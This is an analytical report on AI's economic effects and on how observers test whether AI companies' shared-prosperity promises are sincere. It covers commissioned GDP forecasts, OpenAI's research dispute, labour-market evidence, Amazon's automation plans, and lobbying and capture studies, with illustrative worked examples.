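Google has paid consultants to forecast how much AI will add to the economies of Europe, Canada and parts of Asia. The forecasts depend heavily on how many employers adopt AI and whether people whose work it takes over find equally productive work. OpenAI has its own team of economists, and at least two of them left in 2025 amid complaints that the team's research was turning into advocacy. The United States now has about 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than it would have if its pre-pandemic trend had continued, but nobody yet knows how much of that shortfall is due to AI.

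### From tasks to GDP

Google commissioned Implement Consulting Group's *The economic opportunity of AI in the EU* (2024), which estimated that generative AI, which produces text, images and code, could add €1.2–1.4 trillion, or 8%, to the EU's GDP after ten years if widely adopted. That is a little under 0.8% of extra growth a year. Google soon used the estimate politically. In *AI can boost growth and make Europe more competitive*, Brittin (2024), the company's president for the region, quoted it and wrote that Europe "needs to take a number of urgent actions".

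Implement Consulting Group's *The economic opportunity of AI in Italy* (2024) also arrives at 8% and lists its main sources. They include O*NET, a US database of the tasks in each occupation, and 2023 research by Briggs and Kodnani, economists at the investment bank Goldman Sachs.

Public First's *Hong Kong Economic Opportunity Report 2026 Methodology Note* (2026), also written for Google, explains this kind of calculation in more detail. (This Public First is a consultancy, not the American super PAC network of the same name.) The consultants start with about 800 occupations and 51 types of work activity, and use a language model to classify how far AI could automate or assist each activity. They weight the results by the number of people working in each occupation in Hong Kong and by their earnings. That gives the largest possible gain in productivity, which they convert into added economic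 output. For several estimates, they also assume that adoption rises gradually, as it did with earlier technologies.

A simplified example, with illustrative inputs chosen to produce Implement's 8%, shows how the steps fit together. Suppose that out of every 100 hours of paid work, people spend 40 on tasks that AI can help with. If AI saves a quarter of the time on those tasks, it could free 10 hours. If only employers responsible for 80% of the work adopt AI, it frees eight. If people spend all eight hours on other work as valuable as what they did before, output rises by 8%. The table shows what happens when one assumption changes.

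| Assumption changed | Added GDP | Value for the EU |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8% | €1.3 trillion |
| Adoption is 40% instead of 80% | 4% | €650 billion |
| AI saves 10% of the time instead of 25% | 3.2% | €520 billion |
| People put only half the freed hours to good use | 4% | €650 billion |
| All three changes together | 0.8% | €130 billion |

None of these changes is extreme, yet together they cut the result to a tenth. The original result could also be too low, because AI systems can do far more than in 2024. If they saved half the time on the same tasks instead of a quarter, the gain would be 16%.

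The assumption about freed hours matters most for shared prosperity. If AI takes over someone's work and that person finds nothing else to do, the freed hours add nothing to GDP. Implement Consulting Group's *The economic opportunity of generative AI in the EU*, a summary of the study, includes an "unsuccessful job transition" scenario with a smaller gain and a more optimistic scenario with a gain of 10%. So the 8% that Google quoted assumes that displaced workers mostly find new jobs, which is one of the main things people disagree about. Like any growth figure, it doesn't show who receives the gain.

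Other commissioned studies seem to confirm the European figure, but at least one comes from a firm whose methods are related to Implement's. A year before Implement's study, Public First estimated for Google that generative AI could add €1.2 trillion to the EU economy, according to Brittin (2023), in *Now is the AI opportunity for Europe*. Public First's *Japan's AI Opportunity* bases its headline estimate on Goldman Sachs's method, and Implement drew on the bank's research. If Goldman Sachs overestimated how many tasks AI can do, both consultancies probably did too.

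The studies' estimates of how much time AI would save workers also differ. Public First estimated in 2023 that AI would save the average European worker over 70 hours a year. For Canada, Public First (2024) put the saving at 170 hours. Canadian offices are not that different from European ones, so the gap more likely comes from different assumptions.

In *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), the MIT economist Daron Acemoglu reached a much lower estimate, expecting AI to raise US productivity by less than 1% over ten years. His calculation has a similar structure. It assumes that about a fifth of tasks are exposed to AI, that employers will find it profitable to automate just under a quarter of those within the decade, and that doing so will save about 27% on the labour involved. In the example above, those numbers would free only 1.2 hours out of 100. The assumed saving per task is close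 to the example's, so nearly all the difference comes from how many tasks AI can do and how many employers use it for them.

Acemoglu's estimate now looks too low. His figure for how much automation would be profitable came from a study of image-recognition systems, and AI agents in 2026 often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day. The fair range for the ten-year gain is very wide, so a government shouldn't plan its budget around either number.

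#### Counting jobs created but not jobs lost

A more basic flaw in Public First's method for estimating new jobs is that it doesn't subtract any jobs that AI eliminates. The method adds up potential jobs in AI software and services, in data centres and chip-making, and in new businesses that AI makes possible. Public First calls the result "deliberately conservative" because it leaves out wider demand for workers, but an economy could gain 100,000 jobs by this count while losing 300,000 others.

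The consultants' estimate of what Google's existing products contribute relies partly on the company's own numbers. For search advertising, they multiply what businesses spend on Google's ads by eight, a return taken from Google's methodology. If Hong Kong businesses spent $1 billion, the consultants would attribute $8 billion of economic activity to Google. That figure would be right only if the businesses would have made none of those sales through other advertising or word of mouth.

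### The dispute inside OpenAI's research team

Tom Cunningham left OpenAI's economic research team in September 2025. In a farewell message, Cunningham told colleagues that the team was torn between doing serious research and acting as the company's "de facto advocacy arm", according to eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research* (2025), a summary of reporting by WIRED. At least one other team member also left. People who spoke to WIRED anonymously said OpenAI had become warier of publishing research on harms such as job losses, and preferred to promote positive findings.

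OpenAI denies suppressing research. Its spokesperson, Rob Friedlander, said the company had expanded its economic research since hiring its first chief economist, Aaron Chatterji, in 2024. Friedlander added that the team studies where AI may cause disruption as well as where it brings benefits.

An internal message from Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, is more informative than the public denial. Kwon wrote after Cunningham left that OpenAI should still talk about hard subjects, but that as the company putting AI into the world it was "expected to take agency for the outcomes". Landymore reports in *OpenAI Researcher Quits, Saying Company Is Hiding the Truth* that Kwon also wanted the company to "build solutions" as well as publish. This could be a responsible policy, since a company that discovers a harm ought to act on it. But it could also give managers a reason to hold back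 bad news until they have a remedy to announce, leaving governments to plan without the information in the meantime.

Landymore's claim that the team was acting like a "propaganda arm" is stronger than the words WIRED quoted. One study that critics found suspiciously positive was a September 2025 report on how people use ChatGPT. Cunningham co-wrote OpenAI's research on ChatGPT use, according to *Tom Cunningham*, a staff page at METR, the AI evaluation group where Cunningham now works. The team has also kept studying employment, and in April 2026 it presented its work on the labour market in OpenAI's *Understanding the Labor Market Through Real-World Usage Data*.

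Still, published work can't disprove a complaint about unpublished work. Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, made a similar complaint when he left in 2024, so Cunningham's is harder to dismiss as one person's grievance. OpenAI could answer both complaints by announcing each study when it starts, as medical researchers do with clinical trials, so that outsiders could see which ones it never published.

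### What outsiders can learn from Anthropic's data

Outsiders can combine Anthropic's Economic Index, which tracks how people use Claude, with official statistics. *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market* (Edlich and Slok, 2026), written for the investment firm Apollo, matches the index to 321 US occupations and checks whether pay and employment in the most exposed occupations diverged from the rest after ChatGPT appeared.

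Edlich and Slok found that real wage growth fell by 6.7% in the exposed occupations, with no detectable effect on employment. They put the lost pay at $28 billion a year across 5.8 million workers, or about $4,800 each. They attribute this to employers keeping the gains from AI by holding down wages instead of cutting staff. If that is right, AI is already making some workers poorer than they would have been. Anthropic deserves credit for publishing data that can support an unflattering conclusion.

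Surprisingly, though, the biggest effect, a 24.3% decline, was among service workers, who are not typical Claude users. The study covered only 321 occupations, so a group this narrow may include very few of them, and something unrelated to AI could have affected their pay.

Outsiders can repeat this kind of analysis with other wage data or a different cut-off for heavy exposure. They can't read the conversations behind the index, for good privacy reasons, so they have to trust how Anthropic sorted the conversations into tasks. The index covers only Claude, so an occupation that mostly uses ChatGPT will look less exposed than it is. A request to draft a contract looks the same whether it comes from a lawyer who now works faster or from a firm that has stopped hiring junior lawyers, and only employers' records could show which is the case.

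### Paying for outside research

Technology companies also support researchers who work elsewhere. Andrew McAfee, an academic at MIT, says in *A new report explores the economic impact of generative AI* (2024) that he wrote a report on AI and growth as a visiting fellow at Google, working closely with the company's experts. Google's *AI & Economy Research Program* also has academic advisers, whom the company describes as independent. Working with Google's staff can make research better informed, but researchers who want to keep that access have a reason not to embarrass the company.

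Much more money has gone to RAISE US, a nonprofit that helps American workers adapt to AI. Former Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo, a Democrat, and former Indiana governor Eric Holcomb, a Republican, launched it in June 2026. Two dozen companies and philanthropies supported it, according to the Rockefeller Foundation's *Gina Raimondo and Eric Holcomb Launch RAISE US* (2026). It started with more than $500 million, according to the Associated Press' *CT among first states in group trying to preserve jobs* (2026).

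By late October, RAISE US had commitments of over $735 million, after new gifts from Apple, AT&T, the Bezos family, Google and Walmart. Allen (2026) reported in *RAISE US, new group to help steer AI-era workforce* that the group does not disclose how much each donor gave. Much of its work is training and apprenticeships, but it also has a Policy Lab that will send recommendations to the federal and state governments.

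RAISE US co-wrote a November report that named AI as a possible cause of weak white-collar hiring, so its donors do not seem to have bought its silence about job losses. Any bias is more likely to show in the remedies it studies. Raimondo told Allen that the group would expand training and strengthen the safety net. A newsletter from the staffing firm Kelly Education also lists wage insurance and incentives for companies to keep their workers. Taxpayers would probably bear much of the cost of these policies, and neither list includes a tax on AI companies. OpenAI's research grants are much smaller but compare well, because the company named every winner and one project is about tax.

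### Amazon's plan to hire fewer people

In October 2025 *The New York Times* reported on internal documents from Amazon, the second-largest private employer in the United States. The company's automation team expected robots to let it avoid hiring more than 160,000 US workers by 2027, according to Gizmodo's *Leaked Amazon Plans Say Robots Will Help It Avoid Hiring 600,000 Workers*. That number equals about 13% of Amazon's US workforce of roughly 1.2 million. It could exceed 600,000 by 2033, even though Amazon expected to sell twice as many products. NewsNation's *Amazon hopes robots can replace 600K future hires* adds that the robotics team aimed to automate 75% of operations, which would save about 30 cents per item.

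Amazon's planners also expected a backlash. They considered taking part in community projects and replacing the terms "AI" and "automation" with "advanced technology", according to TechSpot. They also considered calling the machines "cobots", short for collaborative robots. The community projects were meant to make Amazon look like a "good corporate citizen", People Matters reported.

Amazon replied that the documents were incomplete, appeared to reflect one team's view and did not represent its overall hiring strategy. It also denied telling executives to avoid particular words. These are reasonable points, because large companies write many plans they never carry out. *How Augmentation-Washing Hides Labor Automation* (Fox and Shorey, 2025) goes too far in treating the choice of words as settled company practice. But Amazon did not say how many people it expects to hire, which would have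 been the most useful answer.

In public, Amazon emphasises training. Kelly Education's newsletter reports that the company has committed $2.5 billion to a programme called Future Ready 2030, and that more than 300,000 employees have earned degrees or certificates through another programme over 14 years. This training is a substantial help to existing employees, but it does nothing for the people Amazon would never hire, who were the main subject of the leaked plan. TechSpot reported that Amazon expected automation to save it $12.6 billion from 2025 to 2027, about five times the training commitment.

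The plan doesn't show that Amazon lied about jobs, because a company could honestly say it has no plans for mass layoffs while expecting to offer far fewer jobs. Warehouse turnover is high, so a company can shrink its workforce a long way just by not replacing people who leave.

### The missing white-collar jobs

Something similar may be happening in offices. The US has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than it would have if employment had kept growing as it did from 2005 to 2019, according to the November report by RAISE US and the Burning Glass Institute, a labour research group. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) quotes the researchers as saying that the missing workers are "not being hired in the first place".

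The 1.5 million is the gap between 31.9 million actual jobs and a projected 33.4 million, so it depends on the projection being right. The researchers warn that AI may not explain all of it. Interest rates have been higher, and many companies have been correcting for hiring too many people during the pandemic. The timing supports their caution, because white-collar industries have been losing jobs since late 2022, according to the Burning Glass Institute's *Rough time for office workers* (2026), and ChatGPT only came out in November 2022. Few employers could have reorganised their work around it within weeks, so something else must have started the decline.

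Job postings give somewhat clearer evidence of AI's effect. In the year to June 2026, the entry-level share of postings was 3% to 8% below its 2021–2026 average in industries that use AI widely, while it barely changed in the economy as a whole. A general slowdown in hiring wouldn't explain why junior roles fell as a share of the total. But these industries could have cut junior hiring for other reasons, such as having hired too many people in 2021.

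The strongest evidence that AI is partly responsible comes from payroll records. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) used data from ADP, the largest US payroll software provider. It found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI fell by 16% relative to less exposed ones, while employment of experienced workers held steady. The paper controlled for shocks to each firm, which removes much of the effect of interest rates or overhiring because those usually affect the whole firm. The result also held without technology companies in the data. The declines were concentrated in occupations where AI automates work instead of assisting with it.

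That is still not proof. Higher interest rates, for example, could make a firm cut its junior programmers before its junior accountants, and the researchers call their evidence only "consistent with" an effect of AI. The finding also conflicts with Edlich and Slok's. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that employers adjusted mainly through employment and hardly at all through pay, whereas Edlich and Slok found the opposite. This may be partly because Edlich and Slok looked at whole occupations, where stable employment among older workers could hide a fall among the young. The payroll study is better evidence about what has happened to young workers because it follows individual workers by age.

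Evidence on recent graduates is similar. Hill (2026), in *A Clearer Picture of AI and the College Job Market*, reviewed new research on college majors and concluded that the case for AI's role had become stronger, but that the correction in technology hiring was still part of the explanation. Gioino (2026), in *College grads shut out of AI-exposed majors*, reported that graduates in the affected fields were settling for lower-paid work in shops and restaurants. Gaines (2026), in *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder*, reported that new graduates also have a higher unemployment rate than workers in general, but that economists disagree about whether AI is to blame.

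Even if AI caused the entire shortfall in white-collar jobs, the loss would be about 4.5% of the projected jobs, far below Dario Amodei's forecast that AI could displace half of entry-level office jobs. But the period his forecast covers hasn't ended, and a fall in hiring affects beginners first, so the 4.5% figure understates the effect on them.

This evidence also shows a weakness in the help that AI companies propose. Anthropic and OpenAI would tie extra help mainly to unemployment or job losses, but a graduate who takes a job in a shop is not unemployed, and a position that an employer never advertises does not count as a job loss. Irwin and Brown describe a different proposal from Gene Sperling, an economic adviser to three Democratic presidents. He wants governments to use revenue from AI's productivity gains to create jobs in areas such as caregiving and education, and to aim for full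 employment instead of compensating people afterwards. Companies that prefer automatic triggers could at least add one based on how many young people get jobs in the occupations they trained for.

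## How observers test whether the promises are public relations

Observers judge a company's sincerity by what it gives up for its promises, how its actions differ from its talk, how it influences policy, and whether its lobbying matches its public claims. These methods are much better at finding a gap between promise and conduct than at explaining it. Most studies of AI companies deal with safety and regulation in general, so they provide little direct evidence about sharing wealth.

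Critics who call a promise public relations can mean several things. In *Anti-Regulatory AI*, Yew and Judge (2025) distinguish washing, where a company exaggerates the good it does, from pretext, where it gives a respectable reason in place of its real one. A company can also frame an issue by stressing only the facts that suit it. Outsiders can often expose washing by comparing a company's press releases with its record, but they need evidence of motive to prove a pretext.

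### What a promise costs

In *Job Market Signaling* (1973), the economist Michael Spence explained why employers might value a degree even if it taught nothing useful. If studying is easier for able workers, a degree helps employers identify them, because other people won't find it worth the effort. By the same logic, a company's act shows sincerity only if an insincere company would find it too expensive to copy.

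Suppose a company spends $10 million on grants and expects $15 million worth of goodwill in return. Observers can't infer its motive from the grants, because an insincere company would do the same. But an insincere company would not give away $1 billion if it expected to get back only $300 million. A company would do that only if it valued the benefit to other people at $700 million or more.

Outsiders rarely know what a company expects in return for an offer. Friendlier regulation, for example, could compensate OpenAI's owners for the stake the company offered the government. Observers can therefore only adjust their estimate of how likely the company is to be sincere. Suppose they think half of all AI companies are sincere, and that 60% of sincere companies and 30% of insincere ones would make such an offer. Out of 100 companies, 30 sincere and 15 insincere ones would make it, so the offer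 raises the estimated chance that a company is sincere from 50% to 67%.

A company's sacrifice is also evidence only about the cause it was made for, and Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon was not about sharing wealth. Promises that require no sacrifice still have some value, because employees and journalists can quote them back to the company later.

### Talk and action kept apart

A company can break its promises without anyone lying. The sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan (1977), in *Institutionalized Organizations*, argued that organisations often adopt policies and create departments because outsiders expect it, then keep these separate from their daily work. An AI company could have one team that writes about dividends for citizens and another that lobbies for permits and lower taxes, and each team could believe in its work and rarely speak to the other.

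In *The Organization of Hypocrisy* (1989), the Swedish organisation theorist Nils Brunsson took the idea further, arguing that when groups make incompatible demands, an organisation can satisfy some of them with talk and others with action. The talk can even make the opposite action easier, because people who like what they hear may stop pressing for more. On this theory, a company might satisfy the public by proposing a dividend and satisfy its investors by campaigning against the tax that would fund it.

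Brunsson's theory has a weakness: it fits almost any gap between promises and conduct, since every large company has separate departments. Observers can test it if they can find out who approves the lobbying agenda and whether the people who wrote the promise have any say over it. The timing of promises is weaker evidence. Under the theory, companies should make generous promises when public anger is high, but a sincere company might respond to anger in the same way.

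### Studies of regulatory capture

*Law Proofing the Future* (Dickinson, 2026) quotes the economist George Stigler, who wrote in 1971 that regulation is generally "acquired by the industry". In the classic version of this theory, established companies want strict rules because the rules keep newcomers out.

*How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) uses a broader definition of capture, which also covers rules that are too weak. Under this definition, a policy counts as capture only if it harms the public interest and resulted from industry influence. This excludes bad laws that companies had no part in and lobbying that fails.

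Researchers held 17 interviews in January and February 2024 with policy experts from government, universities, think tanks and advocacy groups. In 15 interviews, experts named agenda-setting (influence over which problems and solutions policymakers discuss) as an important channel of industry influence. Direct advocacy came up in 13, influence over academics in 10, and control of information in nine. Most interviewees did not think companies had already captured US policy on general-purpose AI. They worried mainly about weak or absent regulation.

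Only three interviews touched on companies using rules to hold back competitors. One expert said that regulatory barriers hardly matter when a single training run costs a billion dollars. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which opposes a central AI regulator, also says that technology companies have rarely lobbied for such barriers in recent decades. The classic theory that companies seek regulation to hold back competitors is therefore a poor starting point for judging AI companies, though it could still be right about a particular bill.

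The interviews included nobody then working for a developer of general-purpose AI, so the study's findings are outsiders' views of what companies do. The interviewer also showed people a table of possible channels before asking which ones mattered, and this may have prompted some answers. Interviewees named 14 goals for AI regulation, and economic security came up in only one interview. If experts can't agree on what the public interest is, they will find it hard to agree on whether a company has captured policy.

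#### Safety techniques as arguments against regulation

Yew and Judge examine six techniques that companies present as protecting the public. Encryption, training on data spread across many devices, and artificially generated data may help a company argue that privacy laws don't apply. Releasing models openly, testing them for dangers, and using AI to supervise other AI can encourage lawmakers to rely on voluntary standards.

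Their best example is safety testing. Companies say their tests are rigorous enough to support voluntary commitments, but also that the science of testing is too young for detailed laws. In its 2024 response to SB 1047, the California safety bill, Anthropic called this immaturity a reason "not to legislate too prescriptively, too early". The two claims are in tension, but both can be right, because a test may be good enough to guide a company's own decision and still change too fast to write into law. OpenAI describes its prosperity proposals as exploratory, which similarly leaves the company free of obligations in the meantime.

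Yew and Judge don't measure how often any of this changes a law. They also accept that the techniques may protect people even when helping a company avoid regulation.

#### Counting capture in the news

*Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (2026), by Birhane, Angius and colleagues, lists 27 mechanisms by which companies influence regulation, including lobbying, hiring former officials and "ethics washing". The researchers looked for these mechanisms in 100 news articles and found 249 instances. Nearly half the articles contained an argument that the researchers saw as justifying capture, most often that regulation stifles innovation.

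The count depends heavily on which articles the researchers read. Lobbying was mentioned in 40% of the 25 articles taken from a pool their own group had collected, but in only 3% of the 75 Reuters articles found through a systematic search. Judgement also played a large part. Two people read each article separately, and at first they identified exactly the same mechanisms in only 21 of the 100 articles and none in common in 35. They settled their differences by discussion.

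Birhane and colleagues urge policymakers to treat capture as an emergency, but they say their study doesn't show what caused any policy. Many of the 249 instances might not count as capture under Wei and colleagues' definition, because a private meeting or an argument about innovation doesn't necessarily lead to a harmful policy. The list of mechanisms is more useful than the total. It includes presenting private interests as public benefits, which critics suspect companies of doing when they promise shared prosperity.

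#### Evidence in public comments

Companies could also gain influence by overwhelming officials with technical evidence. Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, using 2,664 comments that companies, universities, advocacy groups and others sent to US federal agencies on 40 proposed AI rules and requests for information.

They found the reverse of what the theory suggests. In comments of equal length, advocacy groups, universities, government bodies and trade groups cited 1.7 to 2.4 times as many sources as businesses. Universities cited about eight times as many research articles as businesses, which relied mostly on websites. Businesses were no more likely than others to cite their own work, although 38 organisations of various kinds made 55% of all self-citations.

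This is good evidence against one theory of how companies influence regulators, but it doesn't show that companies have little influence. A company may not need citations if officials already treat it as the expert, and it can make its case in private meetings. The business category includes companies of every kind, so the finding is not specifically about AI developers. Tran and colleagues also couldn't tell whether any citation changed a regulator's mind.

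### Scoring lobbying against public claims

Some campaigners compare a company's statements with its actions. *Artificial Guarantees*, a list by the AI-risk campaign group ControlAI, pairs Sam Altman's support for regulation with OpenAI's lobbying to weaken EU rules. Readers can grasp such a list quickly, but its editors choose which statements to include and can leave out details that favor the company. For example, OpenAI's paper for EU officials offered some reasonable alternatives to the rules it opposed.

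Bloomberg Government's *The Web of Tech Power Fighting to Shape the Future of AI Policy* (2026) reported a record $130 million in AI lobbying in 2025. Such totals cover more activity but don't show what the lobbying was for or against. Ratings of companies' social and environmental conduct don't provide this information either. A study reported by Fortune (2023) found that most of the firms producing these ratings measured at most a quarter of a company's lobbying practices. They often left out lobbying through trade associations.

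InfluenceMap, a think tank that studies companies' effect on climate policy, uses a more systematic method. It collects up to several hundred pieces of evidence about a company, including advertising, executives' speeches and letters to officials, and scores each piece by whether it supports or opposes the policies needed to limit global warming. InfluenceMap's *LobbyMap Scores* covers 1,000 companies and 330 industry associations.

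#### A worked example

Researchers could score prosperity promises in a similar way. For example, an invented company, Tern AI, says publicly that everyone should share in AI's gains. Researchers would score its position on four policies from −2 (strong opposition) to +2 (strong support), the range in an older guide by InfluenceMap. They would score its public statements separately from what it tells officials.

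| Policy | Public statements | What it told officials |
|---|---|---|
| A public fund that AI companies pay into | +2 | 0 |
| A higher tax on AI companies' profits | +1 | −2 |
| Aid for people who lose work | +2 | +1 |
| Full local taxes on data centres | +1 | −1 |
| Average | +1.5 | −0.5 |
| Average on a scale from 0 to 100 | 87.5 | 37.5 |

The last line uses a scale from 0 (full opposition) to 100 (full support), with 50 as neutral. Tern's own score is 62.5 if both columns count equally, and 50 if what it told officials counts three times as much as its public statements.

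The next step is to score Tern's trade associations. Tern sits on the board of an influential association that scores 20 and is an ordinary member of a less influential one that scores 60. In InfluenceMap's older method, researchers rate the strength of each relationship and the influence of each association from 1 to 10, then multiply the two ratings to get the association's weight. If the first association gets 8 for relationship and 9 for influence, its weight is 72. If the second gets 3 and 6, its weight is 18. The weighted average is (20 × 72 + 60 × 18) ÷ 90, or 28.

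Finally, the researchers combine the two scores. If the associations count for 30% of the total, Tern gets 62.5 × 0.7 + 28 × 0.3, or about 52. InfluenceMap's *LobbyMap Methodology* treats scores between 50 and 75 as mixed, and scores below 50 as increasingly obstructive. If the associations counted for half, Tern would get about 45 and move from mixed to obstructive, though its conduct would be the same. The overall score also hides the most informative result, which is the 50-point difference between the scores for what Tern told the public and what it told officials.

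#### Why prosperity is harder to score

InfluenceMap can measure companies against the findings of the UN's climate science panel. No body has similar authority on how to share the gains from AI. Researchers could use each company's own promises as the standard, but a company that promised nothing could never fail. They could instead choose the policies themselves, but a company that disagreed with those policies would look insincere.

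Evidence is also harder to find. US lobbying reports don't give companies' positions, so the second column would depend mainly on published letters, comments and leaks. InfluenceMap uses freedom of information requests to get more, but acknowledges that it can't see undisclosed meetings. It also doesn't measure whether a company's lobbying changed a policy. An imperfect score would still be useful if researchers published the evidence behind each number and applied the same rules to every company.

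### Whether companies kept earlier commitments

Whether companies kept past promises is some of the best evidence about whether they will keep new ones. In 2023 and 2024, 16 companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, mostly about safety. They included testing models before release, protecting model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and using AI to help with society's greatest challenges. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored each company on what it had publicly disclosed. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was just over half. On protecting model weights, the average was 17% and 11 companies scored zero.

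A zero doesn't prove that a company left its weights unprotected, because a company with strong security would also get zero if it published nothing about it. The audit measures whether outsiders can confirm that a company kept its word. It is still fair to criticize companies for a zero, because the public has little reason to trust a voluntary commitment that nobody can check.

A promise of resources is easier to check. In July 2023 OpenAI promised 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, over four years, for research on controlling superintelligent AI. Fortune reported in May 2024 that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down the research team's requests for computing power, and the company disbanded the team that month. OpenAI had not strictly broken the promise, because the four years had not run out, but it no longer had the team meant to do the research.

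Neither case was about sharing wealth, and a company might treat a promise of money differently. But both suggest that when a company makes a promise, observers should ask then how it will report its progress, because that is when it has the most reason to agree to report.

### Four explanations for a gap

An audit or score may reveal a gap between a company's promises and its conduct. The gap could come from insincerity, but also from divided departments, competition that puts a company at a disadvantage if it acts alone, or honest disagreement about which policy brings prosperity. The table shows what would help to tell insincerity from the other causes.

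| Explanation | What the company would probably do | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Insincerity | Promote the promise when a tax or rule threatens it, then let it drop | It keeps paying after public attention has moved on |
| Divided departments | Correct its lobbying once leaders notice the conflict | Leaders know about the conflict and leave it alone |
| Competition | Refuse to act alone but support a rule that binds its rivals too | It opposes the rule even when every rival must obey |
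| Honest disagreement | Give the same reasons in private and support an alternative that costs it about as much | Every alternative it supports happens to be cheaper for it |

Competition is a reasonable explanation when a company refuses to pay a tax its rivals would escape. It is a weaker one when the company opposes a national tax that covers them all, although the company can still point to Chinese competitors, as OpenAI has done in opposing state safety laws. A company's position on capital gains tax is a particularly useful test because the competition argument hardly applies to a tax that shareholders would pay and that would leave the company its money for computing and research.

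Companies that oppose AI laws may well disagree with them honestly, because there are good arguments against some of these laws. Dickinson argues that laws written for a new technology tend to protect established companies and discourage experiments, and that older general laws on fraud, injury and contracts are usually enough. Someone who believes this could oppose an AI bill and still sincerely want everyone to benefit from AI. But the argument is about laws aimed at particular technologies, so it gives a company little reason to oppose a general tax on profits or wealth.

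Internal documents would provide the strongest evidence. A message describing a dividend proposal as a way to head off a tax would suggest insincerity, while a record of lobbyists learning about the proposal from the news would suggest that departments were acting separately. Outsiders mostly get such documents through lawsuits and leaks, and a leaker may leave out other documents that explain the leaked ones. In Wei and colleagues' study, interviewees disagreed about why companies sometimes support regulation. Some thought companies cared about public safety, while others suspected that they wanted to embarrass a competitor or turn their existing practices into law.

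Several explanations can be true of the same company at once. For example, its founder may believe in a public fund while its finance chief hopes the fund is never created and its lobbyists have never heard of it.

### Whether a self-interested proposal can still be useful

A proposal can help the public even if the company made it for selfish reasons. One of Wei and colleagues' interviewees said that large companies may want the law to require what they already do, so that their competitors have to spend money catching up. Such a law would still benefit the public if the practice protects people. A share of OpenAI would likewise be worth the same to citizens even if the company gave it only to improve its reputation. This is a good reason to judge a proposal mainly by who would pay, who would benefit and whether anyone could enforce it.

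Critics object that companies' proposals determine which ideas politicians consider. One expert told Wei and colleagues that companies' voluntary safety commitments "essentially" set the agenda for regulation. Another worried that the measures companies choose draw attention away from jobs and inequality. AI Now Institute's *Recasting Regulation as a Barrier to Innovation* argues that industry had persuaded the US government to defer to its expertise on AI safety. It adds that much of the industry then fought SB 1047, even though the bill applied to very few models.

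The same thing could happen with shared prosperity. If the debate starts from a voluntary offer of 5%, a compulsory 10% sounds radical, and stronger unions or competition law may never come up. The objection is serious, but rejecting a useful offer wouldn't solve the problem. Before negotiating with a company, governments could instead ask unions, economists and consumer groups for their own proposals, and publish the expected cost and payment per person for each. Companies would still have a say, but theirs would no longer be the only proposal with published figures.
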